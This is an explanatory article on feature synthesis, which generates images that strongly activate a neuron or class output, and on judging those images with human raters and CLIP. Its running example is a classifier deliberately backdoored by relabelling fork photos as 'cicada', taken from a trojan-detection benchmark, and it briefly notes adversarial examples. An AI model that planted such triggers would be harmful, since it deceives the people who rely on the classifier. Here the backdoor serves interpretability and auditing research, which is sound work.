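# Feature synthesis: reconstructing what a neuron or classifier responds to, and scoring the result with people and CLIP

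## What is being reconstructed, and what would count as success?

Feature synthesis is a family of methods for finding out what a part of a neural network has learned to detect. A researcher picks one part, generates images that activate it strongly, and examines what they show. Most of this work uses networks that process images, because people can inspect images directly. Generating the images is now fairly routine, but there is still no routine way to tell when to trust them.

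### Units and the features they respond to

An image classifier is a network that takes an image, encoded as numbers for the colours of its pixels, and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Many classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, such as bullfrog, ladle and cicada. The network computes its scores through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in the image, and the grid of activations from one detector is called a channel.

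The last layer holds one number per category, called the class output. This can be either the logit, which is the raw score for a category, or the probability, which the network computes by comparing that logit with all the others. The choice matters when optimizing an image to increase a class output. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, pointed out that the easiest way to raise the probability of one class is often to make the other classes unlikely, which may not make the image look any more like that class.

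A unit is the thing under study, such as a neuron, a channel or a class output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats anything that turns the network's input into a single number as a unit. This includes directions in activation space, which are weighted mixtures of many neurons. The target model is the network that contains the unit, as distinct from any other network that helps make or grade the images.

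A unit responds to a feature (a property of the input) if its activation is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described several units in the classifier InceptionV1. Each unit in one family responds to curves of a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and does not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Another unit responds to dog heads in any pose. A third responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property that these share. An accurate description of what a unit responds to may therefore need more than one word, or have to list several separate features.

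A unit is a function that assigns a number to every possible image. For Oikarinen and colleagues, the goal of an explanation is to approximate that function in a form a person can understand. A reconstruction is a method's attempt at such an approximation, usually about ten pictures or a short phrase. It has to leave out nearly everything about the function, and the difficulty is keeping the right part.

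### Finding images or making them

The obvious way to study a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the target model and select the ones that activate the unit most, which are called natural examples. They are the kind of input the network was built for, and a researcher can also look at photographs that activate the unit only moderately. Natural examples can help correct a wrong guess about what the unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose synthesized image looked like the top of a dog's head. A more varied set of synthesized images suggested that fur texture mattered more, and the natural examples were broadly consistent with this. One of them was a spoon with much the same colour and texture as dog fur.

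Properties that occur together in photographs are hard to distinguish by looking at photographs. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two units with nearly the same top images, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is.

The pattern a neuron appears to respond to also depends on which collection is searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels included one about a character pulling a document out of a briefcase. Each list looked coherent on its own. Across four collections, the neurons they examined showed 2.5 distinct patterns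 on average. These results don't show whether image networks have the problem to the same degree, but nothing about the procedure prevents it.

The alternative is to generate an image that activates the unit. The idea goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who wrote in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that searching only the training and test sets was needlessly restrictive. They started from random pixels, repeatedly adjusted them to raise a unit's activation, and named the technique activation maximization. Their networks were small and trained on handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. Most random starting points led to roughly the same pattern.

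An image produced by this process, or a closely related one, is called a feature visualization. The approach is still used on much larger networks. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies it to pathology models, and *DEXTER* (2025) combines it with the image generator Stable Diffusion to activate both neurons in middle layers and class outputs.

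Synthesis is useful for finding what causes a neuron to fire. According to Olah and colleagues, everything in the resulting image is there because it made the neuron fire more, whereas a natural example also contains incidental details. They still recommend using both, since natural examples test how the neuron behaves in practice and may reveal a second kind of input that excites it.

### A classifier that takes forks for cicadas

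Natural examples also have a more basic limit because they can't reveal a response to something none of them contains. Suppose a classifier outputs "cicada" for any image with a fork in it, and an inspector has only photographs of animals. When the inspector ranks them by the cicada output, cicadas come out on top, as expected. Studying the same photographs more carefully won't reveal the response to forks, because none of them contains a fork. A synthesis method might reveal it, because it searches over possible images, including pictures of forks.

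Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a classifier much like this. They took a standard ImageNet network, used a separate detector to find training photographs containing forks, and changed the labels of some of them to "cicada". They relabelled about 1 in every 1,500 images, which would be about 850 in the full training set. Then they trained the network for two more passes over the altered data.

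An association planted in this way is a trojan, and the feature that sets it off, here the fork, is its trigger. The network in question carried twelve trojans, and its accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would give little hint of what was wrong. (ImageNet does contain forks, or there would have been nothing to relabel. The inspector's ignorance is a condition of the exercise: the synthesis methods have to manage without any images that show the trigger.)

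Trojans, which security researchers usually study as attacks, are useful for judging reconstructions because whoever planted the trojan knows what triggers it. Researchers can therefore test whether a reconstructed picture helps people identify the trigger, such as a fork, and Casper and colleagues built a benchmark around this test. A plausible picture for an ordinary unit can't be checked this way, because nobody knows beforehand what the unit responds to.

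The researcher knows the rule for changing labels, but the network may have learned a different rule from those labels. When Casper and colleagues tried the fork trojan on photographs outside the training set, the network classified only 30.8% of the fork photographs as cicadas. "Fork" is therefore a loose description of what the network responds to, even though it is the right word for the trigger. The network may respond mainly to large forks, or to forks lying on plates, but the success rate alone is not enough to tell.

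### CLIP, a grader that reads captions

Showing pictures to people is slow and costs money, so researchers would like a machine to do the grading. The usual candidate is CLIP, which was developed at OpenAI and presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP has two networks, called encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length, so images and text become points in one shared space.

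Radford and colleagues trained the pair on 400 million internet images and their accompanying text. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 images and their texts, which allows about a billion possible pairings, only 32,768 of them real. Training moved the real pairs closer together in the space and pushed the false ones apart.

A matching image and caption therefore end up near each other, which lets CLIP classify images without a fixed list of categories. In this method, called zero-shot classification, someone writes a description of each option, the text encoder places the descriptions in the space, and the image gets the label of the closest description. Classifying this way, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an earlier standard classifier, on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million examples.

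CLIP can label a reconstruction the same way. Given a synthesized image and the options "fork", "apple" and "sandwich", it picks the option nearest to the image. CLIP has no access to the target model, so it can measure whether an image resembles a fork but not whether the image affects the cicada output.

### Four things a good score might mean

People, CLIP and the target model can all act as graders, and they tend to answer different questions. There are at least four worth keeping apart:

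- Does the image drive the unit?
- Can a viewer name what the image shows?
- Can the viewer then predict how the unit responds to new images?
- Is the named feature the one that actually causes the behaviour?

It is easy to check whether an image drives the unit by running the target model on it and reading the activation, but this is a weak test. *Feature Visualization* reports that activation maximization without any constraint on the image produces noise and fine repeating patterns to which the network responds strongly. An image like that could produce a very high cicada logit and still make no sense to any viewer. A clear picture of a cicada would also drive the output, but it wouldn't help someone looking for the fork.

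Naming the trigger requires a viewer, who in the trojan benchmark chooses from eight options, so a random guess is right one time in eight. The target model plays no part in the grading, so an image's score may not reflect its effect on the model. A clear drawing of a fork would get full marks even if it didn't raise the model's cicada output. An image of thin parallel metal bars might raise that output because the bars resemble a fork's tines, yet score nothing because viewers took it for a grill.

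A name can also fit the evidence and still be too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires only for the pets, which are the dogs and the cat. Perhaps the most common way to check a name is to show raters the images that activate the unit and ask whether the name applies. "Animal" gets a perfect score on this test because it fits all three pets, even though it also fits the three images that do not activate the unit. "Dog" is too narrow, since the unit fires for both dogs but also for the cat. Dividing the number of images where the name applies and the unit fires by the number where at least one of these is true gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5, which is the right order. Calculating this score requires raters to also see images that do not activate the unit.

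Asking people to predict a channel's responses is closer to the purpose of an explanation than asking them to name what the channel detects. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) showed people either synthesized or natural reference images for a channel, then asked which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. People were right 82% of the time with synthesized images and 92% with natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

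That is an advantage, at least for a machine viewer. Gu and colleagues gave a similar task to the AI model GPT-5.6-Terra, using units that respond to fine details in bird photographs. In one setting, it chose correctly 62.8% of the time when given a written description of the unit and 66.3% when given the top images. The same model had written the descriptions after looking at the top images, so the descriptions left out some of the useful information in them.

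The result of a prediction test depends heavily on which images it includes. Someone who believes that the cicada output responds only to cicadas will be right about almost any collection of photographs with few forks in it. Someone who has found the trojan, and expects every photograph of a fork to be classified as a cicada, will be wrong about more than two thirds of those photographs, despite knowing much more about what is wrong with the classifier.

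Casper and colleagues warn that even when a synthesized image is easy to interpret, it may affect the network through some hidden pattern rather than through what people recognise in it. Suppose a patch shows a fork on a glittering background, and the glitter is what drives the cicada output. Viewers who answer "fork" match the answer key, because a fork is the planted trigger, but the fork in that patch has no effect on the output. Detecting this requires varying the fork and the glitter separately and measuring the output.

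Oikarinen and colleagues think an ideal explanation of a neuron or channel in the middle of the network would describe both what excites it and what effects it has. A neuron might respond very reliably to forks but have almost no influence on the cicada output. Even an accurate picture of what excites the neuron doesn't show whether it influences that output. Showing this requires changing the neuron's activation and measuring what happens to the output.

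## How does optimising an image reveal what a neuron responds to?

Because a trained network is a fixed calculation, a computer can work out how a unit's activation would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Activation maximization uses this information to adjust the pixels over a few hundred or a few thousand steps to increase the activation. The simplest version produces noise, and most research in this field has tried to remove the noise without also removing what the unit detects.

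### The objective and the update

Write a(x) for the unit's activation on an image x. The program searches for the image that gives the largest value of

a(x) − λR(x)

R(x) is a penalty, a number that is large when an image has a specified flaw, such as being very grainy. The constant λ sets how heavily the penalty counts, and setting it to zero leaves plain activation maximization. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) uses this general form of the problem.

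Each step of the search, called gradient ascent, replaces the current image with a slightly better one:

x ← x + η × gradient of [a(x) − λR(x)]

The gradient is a list of rates of change, one for each pixel value, and η is the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that training a network uses much the same calculation. Training adjusts the network's weights, but here they stay frozen and the input changes. The search usually ends at a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, although a very different image might activate the unit more.

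A unit simple enough to solve by hand shows why the optimised image reveals what the unit responds to. Suppose the unit has two input pixels and computes 3x₁ + 4x₂. Brighter pixels always give a higher activation, so there is no best image unless we limit the brightness. One way is to fix the length of the input, so that x₁² + x₂² = 1. Using only the first pixel then gives an activation of 3, and using only the second gives 4. The best image is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 5 and has the same proportions as the weights (3, 4).

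The same holds for any number of pixels. A linear unit with weights w has activation w·x, which equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. If both lengths are fixed, the activation is highest when the angle is zero, so the best input is proportional to w. Penalising the length of x instead of fixing it gives the same result up to scale, because w·x − λ|x|² is largest at x = w/(2λ). The optimised image for a linear unit is therefore a picture of its weights. If the weights are positive on the left half of a patch and negative on the right, the image is bright on the left and dark on the right, which shows that the unit detects a vertical edge.

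In a deep network, the gradient is different for every image, so the optimized image reflects all the layers between the pixels and the unit rather than any one set of weights. Zhu and Cangelosi optimized images for channels throughout MobileNet, a small convolutional classifier. Early layers gave edges and fine stripes, and middle layers gave honeycombs, grids and spirals. Later layers gave textures resembling fur and eyes, which nobody could have read directly from the weights.

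### Where the noise comes from

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear unit takes them all as input, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. Adding 0.01 to each number with a positive weight and subtracting 0.01 from each number with a negative weight raises the activation by about 15, yet nobody would notice the change in the picture. A deep network has the same weakness wherever it responds roughly linearly to small changes, and attackers exploit this to build adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a classifier err.

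The network's design also affects the noise. Many convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through, either by skipping positions or by pooling each block of neighbouring values into one number. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the noise to these operations. When the program works backwards through them, some pixels get a larger gradient than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern that thousands of updates then add to the image. The authors say they don't fully understand why such patterns form.

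Patterns like this are high-frequency, meaning that they change over a few pixels, whereas most of the content of a photograph varies more slowly. The noise does drive the unit hardest, but the search covers every possible image, including an enormous number that the network would never receive. Researchers therefore add a prior, which is any constraint that favours some kinds of picture over others. *Feature Visualization* arranges priors on a spectrum, from no constraint at all to picking real photographs from a dataset, with trained image generators close to the photographic end. Stronger priors give more natural pictures but make it harder to tell how much of a picture comes from the unit.

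### Smoothing and shaking the image

The most direct remedy is a total-variation penalty, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. One version adds up the squared differences. In a row of six pixels, the alternating pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 5, a sharp edge (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) has a penalty of 1, and a gradual slope from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 has a penalty of 0.2. The penalty suppresses the checkerboard, but it also favours a blurry boundary over a sharp one. Blurring the image a little after every step has a similar effect. Both techniques assume that the unit responds to something smooth, and can weaken real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while mostly preserving its edges, reduces this loss somewhat.

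A second remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step, so that the program maximizes the average activation over many slightly different versions of the image. This works against fine patterns because they depend on exact alignment. When a checkerboard shifts by one pixel, it becomes its own negative, so the two versions' contributions to a linear unit cancel, whereas a fork shifted by one pixel still looks like a fork. For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

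This assumes that small movements don't matter to the unit. The assumption is reasonable for an object category, since a classifier should recognise a cicada wherever it appears in the image. It is less reasonable for a unit that detects a very fine texture, because the random movements could suppress the texture as if it were noise.

### Drawing the image in a different way

So far the program has adjusted pixels, but it can adjust any set of numbers that determines an image. For instance, the Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency and direction. The program can adjust these waves and convert them back to pixels for the network. *Feature Visualization* does this, and scales the waves so that low frequencies, which dominate real photographs, change more easily. It also accounts for the way colours tend to vary together in the training images.

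Scaling a wave multiplies its optimisation step by the square of the scale. Suppose each wave's strength x equals a scale s times an adjustable number z. A small change in z changes x by s times as much, so the gradient for z is s times the gradient for x. The step in z is therefore proportional to s, and the resulting step in x is proportional to s². A high-frequency wave with a scale of 0.1 moves a hundredth as far as a low-frequency wave with a scale of 1 and the same gradient for x. The program can still build up a high-frequency pattern, but only if the gradient keeps pointing in the same direction for many steps.

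This technique doesn't change which image is best, but it changes the path of the search and so which local maximum it reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the technique only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. The images were still improving after very many steps, which suggests that ordinary pixel search might eventually reach the same result. But the technique reduced high-frequency patterns even with every other prior switched off.

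*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) uses a small neural network to draw the picture. This network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. The program adjusts the CPPN's weights until the picture strongly activates the unit. Because the same weights determine every point, nearby points tend to have related colours, and the picture can have any resolution. The results have smooth, glowing curves, but their style depends heavily on the CPPN's architecture, with deeper CPPNs drawing finer detail, so a viewer shouldn't take the curves as evidence about the unit.

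The same article shows how to mark the parts of an image that don't matter. The program gives each pixel an adjustable opacity, places the image over a new random background at every step, and multiplies the objective by one minus the average opacity. Areas that contribute little to the activation become transparent. This is useful for a single neuron, which may respond to only part of the picture, because the viewer can't otherwise easily tell the important parts from the rest.

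### More than one picture

A unit that responds to several things will often yield a picture of only one of them, because the search stops at a single maximum. *Feature Visualization* deals with this by optimizing several images together and penalizing similarity between them. Two images count as similar if the same pairs of channels in a layer fire together about as strongly in both, regardless of where in the image this happens. For one neuron, this method produced images of various types of ball.

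The main weakness of the reward for difference is that it has nothing to do with the unit. It can introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes, because they make one image unlike another. It also doesn't separate the varieties neatly. For the ball neuron, a researcher might want one picture of a soccer ball and another of a tennis ball, but the images mixed the two.

Diversity is especially important for the classifier that mistakes forks for cicadas. Maximizing its cicada output will probably produce images of cicadas, because the network learned that output mainly from cicadas. A picture with fork tines might be another maximum that the search rarely reaches. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a report on a contest to identify planted trojans, discusses this problem for one of the entries. When a class has many natural features, finding the trojan probably requires generating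 more images at once and carefully tuning the diversity reward, which may be hard to do at scale.

### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues found that the Fourier method failed on newer classifiers. They generated images for all 1,000 ImageNet outputs of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. On average, the images had far more high-frequency content than ImageNet photographs. The researchers didn't see this excess with older networks such as VGG, and adding more random transformations didn't fix the problem.

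This may be too pessimistic. Zhu and Cangelosi later applied a Fourier method to a vision transformer and three convolutional networks. They reported red and black spots for the ladybug output in all four, although the transformer's images were more diffuse. The method can therefore produce something recognisable from a transformer, but they presented only a few classes and judged the pictures by eye, so their result doesn't show that it works reliably on transformers.

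Fel and colleagues' solution is magnitude-constrained optimization, or MACO. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. A sharp edge appears where many waves align. Earlier experiments on human vision had found that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and adjusts only the phases.

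This replaces the penalty with a hard limit, so there is no λ to choose, there are half as many numbers to optimize, and high-frequency waves can't grow until they dominate the image. At each step, MACO still needs to crop the image at random, to about a quarter of its size on average, and add a small amount of random noise. It also averages the gradients over the whole search to produce a transparency map, which fades out the areas where the search made little difference.

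In ablation tests, Fel and colleagues removed MACO's components one at a time and found that the images with the highest class output, or logit, were the least realistic. They measured realism by FID, a distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, for which lower is better. With cropping and noise but no transparency map, the images had a logit of 5.05 and an FID of 208. Removing the cropping raised the logit to 8.18 and the FID to 299, and removing the noise as well raised them to 11.7 and 325. Researchers who prefer MACO's images accept lower activation in exchange for plausibility, which is sensible if they want to understand how the network treats ordinary photographs.

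Other classifiers also recognised MACO's images more often than the Fourier method's. When images were optimised on one ResNet, a separate network, DenseNet, classified them as the intended class 93% of the time with MACO and 25% with the Fourier method. This is good evidence that the images contain features many networks share, but not that they show what is peculiar to the target model. A perfect reconstruction of the fork trojan would fail such a test, because an ordinary classifier would label it a fork rather than a cicada.

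Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to depart from natural magnitudes to expose a spurious feature. For example, a unit may respond to a fine grid, but MACO can include only as much fine detail as the average photograph contains.

The choice of unit can matter as much as the prior. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to picture the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's decision about a photograph. The classifier gave the picture the same label as the photograph 92% of the time for a ResNet-50, but only 11% for a vision transformer. They repeated the test with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Using MACO to picture six of those features instead raised the transformer's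 figure to 99%, while the ResNet's fell to 83%.

### Prototype Generation and the case for weaker priors

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, are wary of priors that make an image attractive without making it informative. Their method goes back to adjusting pixels directly, without the Fourier transform, the fixed magnitudes or any image generator. It first adjusts random noise until the classifier assigns every class about the same probability, then raises the logit of the chosen class over 512 steps. The only priors are random transformations and a penalty on differences between adjacent pixels.

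Those transformations are large. The program may rotate the image by up to 180 degrees, shift it by up to half its width, and scale it by up to 30% in either direction. The prior is still weak in the sense that it barely constrains what the picture contains, since the same transformations apply whether the target is a goldfish or a mosquito net.

Critics had objected that synthesized images excite a network's layers in a way that real images don't, even when both produce the same class. To answer this, Tagade and Rumbelow ranked the activations in each layer by size, then measured how well the ranking for a synthesized image, or prototype, correlated with the ranking for the average of 100 photographs from the same class. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings. Over 11 classes on a ResNet-18, prototypes scored 0.54, individual photographs from the class scored 0.50, and photographs from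 other classes scored 0.41. For the Alaskan malamute class, their prototype scored 0.53, while an image from a standard implementation of the Fourier method scored 0.22.

The improvement over the Fourier image is large, but the comparison with real photographs calls for some caution because a photograph of the wrong class already scores 0.41, so the measure doesn't separate right from wrong classes by much. Tagade and Rumbelow also chose their transformation settings by trying 125 combinations on the goldfish class and keeping the one that scored best on this same measure. Their results show that a search with few assumptions about content can produce fairly natural activations, but not that the picture contains the features that matter most.

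Checking predictions is a better test, and the researchers tried two. The prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. Its accuracy was 60% for darker-skinned people and 72.5% for lighter-skinned people. With 50 photographs in each group, the difference is about six photographs, which could easily be chance. The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, had a much fainter face than the one for "academic gown", so they also predicted that a visible face would make the network more likely to mistake a mortarboard for an academic gown. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The second case is a good example of what feature synthesis is for, because the prototypes suggested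 a mistake that the researchers then found in real photographs.

### DeepInversion: matching averages stored in the network

Another approach is to require the image to produce realistic activations inside the network, instead of specifying what its pixels should look like. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) developed one such method, DeepInversion, in *Dreaming to Distill*. They needed synthetic images good enough to train one network to imitate another without the original training data.

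DeepInversion depends on batch normalization, a component of many convolutional networks that rescales each channel's activations. During training, the network keeps a running record of each channel's mean and variance, which remains in the finished network. DeepInversion generates a batch of images and computes the same two statistics from them. In each layer, it penalizes the distance of the batch's means and variances from the stored values. It adds these penalties to a total-variation penalty, a penalty on overall pixel size, and the usual term that favours the chosen class.

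Yin and colleagues generated images from a ResNet-50 without using any photographs, then classified them with VGG-11, a network of a different design. VGG-11 assigned the intended class to 80.1% of DeepInversion's images, compared with 6.7% of images made with the pixel penalties alone. The DeepInversion images also included suitable surroundings, such as clouds around a balloon and forest below a volcano. The stored statistics cover all 1,000 classes together, so they can't fully explain why clouds appear with balloons. The ResNet-50 has probably learned that association.

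DeepInversion is slow, taking about 2,800 hours on a single graphics processor to produce 215,000 images, or roughly 47 seconds each. It also requires a network with batch normalization, which standard vision transformers lack. Another limitation is that a mean and a variance describe a channel's activations only roughly. For example, if a channel has activations at eight positions, the values 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and so do 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3. In the first case one position has a high activation, as it might if the image contained a single eye. In the second, half the positions have high activations, as they might if eyes covered half the image. DeepInversion's penalty is the same for both. Yin and colleagues assume that the activations follow a bell curve, which a mean and variance would fully describe.

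### VITAL: matching the whole distribution

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that real activations don't consistently follow a bell curve or any other standard shape. Their method therefore compares the full set of values in each channel with those that real reference images produce. For a class output, the references are 50 random photographs from the class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 50 small patches, each from a different photograph, that activate it most.

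The comparison uses a procedure called sort-matching. Suppose a channel has three positions, where the synthesized image currently produces the values (5, 1, 3) and a reference image produces (2, 8, 4):

1. Sort the reference values from smallest to largest, which gives 2, 4, 8.
2. Rank the current values. The 5 is the largest, the 1 is the smallest, and the 3 is in the middle.
3. Give each current value the reference value of the same rank as its target. The 5 gets 8, the 1 gets 2 and the 3 gets 4, so the targets are (8, 2, 4).
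4. Average the squared differences: (9 + 1 + 1)/3 = 11/3, or about 3.67.

The program then changes the image to reduce this number. Here all three activations should rise, the first one most. Comparing the values position by position would give (9 + 49 + 1)/3 = 59/3, and would push the strongest activation from the first position to the second, where the reference has it. Sorting avoids this because it compares how many strong and weak activations there are, wherever they occur. With several references, the program sorts each one and averages the values at each rank before assigning the targets. It repeats the calculation for every channel in a few layers and adds up the results, along with small penalties on pixel differences and overall pixel size.

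This makes it hard for VITAL to fill an image with copies of the same eye, because the copies would produce too many high activations in the eye channels unless the reference photographs also contain many eyes. However, VITAL has less control over where things appear. Later layers respond to arrangements of parts, which helps somewhat with placement, but Görgün and colleagues report trouble with complex scenes and an unrealistic structure in a Persian cat. They attribute the lost local detail to the matching procedure. Even so, VITAL's images were much easier for people and CLIP to identify than MACO's.

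VITAL departs from the objective at the start of this section in a more basic way, because it doesn't maximize the unit's activation. The standard version for class outputs uses the class only to choose reference photographs, and the search then tries to match their activations. A detail can therefore appear in the image without having made the unit fire more, which removes one of the main arguments for synthesis. If grass appears in most photographs of a bird, matching the activations will tend to reproduce the grass, whether or not the unit responds to it.

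For neurons inside the network, Görgün and colleagues weight activations by relevance. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a unit and divides its activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. They then multiply each activation by its relevance before sorting. Suppose an ear channel and a grass channel both have an activation of 6, but their relevance to an ear-detecting neuron is 0.9 and 0, respectively. The weighted values are 5.4 and 0, so only the ear still affects the target.

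Görgün and colleagues also applied the weighting to class outputs. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the standard, unweighted image showed a whole mushroom. With weighting, mainly the cap and its colouring remained, which suggests that the classifier makes little use of the stem. They describe a trade-off between images that people can interpret easily, like the whole mushroom, and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning, like the partial one. The weighted image is only as accurate as the relevance scores, which are themselves estimates.

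Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a class image, including processing the reference photographs, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. VITAL takes two to three minutes to produce an image for an inner neuron.

The need for references is a more serious drawback. Someone inspecting the fork-and-cicada classifier with a clean set of cicada photographs would give VITAL 50 pictures of cicadas and get back a picture of a cicada. Nothing in the matching procedure would push the image towards a fork. If the references came from the altered training data, some would contain forks and a fork might well appear in the result, but the inspector could have found it by looking through the references. VITAL produces clearer pictures, but its search is much more limited to the available photographs, so it is better suited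 to summarizing how a network handles familiar images than to finding unexpected responses.

### Searching over text

All these methods make small changes to an image, which isn't possible with text. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and there is nothing halfway between "fork" and "spoon". The gradient can suggest promising replacements, but a program has to substitute whole tokens and run the model to test them. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) adapts a method of this kind from work on attacking language models. The adapted method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, looks for fluent prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron or direction. Since fluency and activation can conflict, it keeps a range of prompts, each with the highest activation found for its level of fluency. The fluency requirement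 resembles an image prior, but it may be less necessary. In *ADAPT* (2026), a later study of prompt search, prompts found without any fluency requirement tended to be easier to interpret the more strongly they activated the feature, with a correlation of 0.645. The study also considers using fluency to keep the search from getting stuck on gibberish that no single substitution improves.

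## What does an image generator add to the search?

A prompt search can stay within fluent text because a language model can measure fluency. The nearest equivalent for pictures is an image generator, a network trained to turn a set of numbers into a realistic image. The program adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so it only tries images that the generator can produce. The results are much easier to interpret, but some of what they show comes from the generator rather than the unit.

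### Adjusting the generator's input

Write G(z) for the image that a generator G draws from an input z. The program now searches for the z that gives the largest value of

a(G(z)) − λR(z)

Here a is still the unit's activation, but R penalizes unusual inputs to the generator instead of flaws in the image. Both networks stay frozen. At each step, the program computes how the activation changes with each pixel and how each pixel changes with each number in z, then combines the two to get the gradient for z.

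A small example shows how a generator can change the answer. Take the earlier unit that computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, and suppose the generator receives one number, z, and gives both pixels that value. The activation is then 3z + 4z = 7z. If the image must have length 1, the generator's best image is about (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 4.95, compared with 5 for the true best image, (0.6, 0.8). The activation is only slightly lower, but the generator's image wrongly makes both pixels look equally important.

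*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced this approach with a generator that could draw whole photographs. Dosovitskiy and his coauthor Thomas Brox had previously trained the generator to reverse CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, by redrawing a photograph from the activations it produced in one of CaffeNet's layers. The generator was trained to match the original's pixels and activations, and to fool a second network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. To picture a unit, Nguyen and colleagues searched for a code, a set of activations from which the generator would draw an image that excited the unit, instead of taking activations from a photograph. They added a small penalty on the code's size and kept each of its numbers within a range typical of photographs.

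Codes from CaffeNet's earlier layers produced repeated fragments, but codes from a later layer produced coherent objects. The fragments perhaps repeat because each number in an earlier layer's code controls only a small area, and nothing determines how many robins, for example, the picture should contain.

The pictures were best when the target model was CaffeNet itself, and got worse as the target's design became less like CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator may suit CaffeNet best, or that gradients may weaken in deeper networks. So a poor picture of a unit in another network may not mean the unit responds to anything strange.

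### From codes to prompts

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. In models such as Stable Diffusion, a text prompt guides each step. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) objected that the 2016 generator could draw only images like those it had been trained on, which might hide unfamiliar biases. They replaced that generator with a diffusion model trained on a much wider range of images, and optimized the prompt.

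The prompt is "soft", meaning that adjustable numbers replace some of its words. The program draws an image from fresh noise at every step, since a prompt tuned to one noise pattern may not work with any other. For the "padlock" output of one ImageNet classifier, the resulting image showed a wood pattern and no padlock. The optimized numbers needn't correspond to any words, so a viewer still has to interpret the pictures.

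*DEXTER* is a successor that finds actual words:

1. The program takes a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and places a list of adjustable numbers in front of it.
2. BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words, completes the sentence. The adjustable numbers influence its choices.
3. Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence.
4. The target classifier processes the image, and the program adjusts the numbers so that BERT will choose words that activate the unit more strongly.

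Choosing a word is all or nothing, so step 2 has no useful gradient. DEXTER therefore uses a standard approximation that treats the choice as gradual when calculating gradients. The gradient is still very weak after passing back through so many networks, so DEXTER also records which word in each blank has had the best average results and trains the adjustable numbers to make BERT favour that word.

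In a test on 30 ImageNet classes, the classifier assigned the intended class to 75% of the images generated from DEXTER's final prompts, but to only 12% when the program didn't use this record. Prompts that simply named the class achieved 65%. Almost all of DEXTER's advantage over those simple prompts came from 15 classes for which, according to human annotators, the classifier relied mainly on things other than the object itself. DEXTER scored 63% on these classes and the class name 43%, compared with 88% and 86% on the other 15. This makes sense, because an object's name poorly describes what excites a unit that responds mainly to the surroundings.

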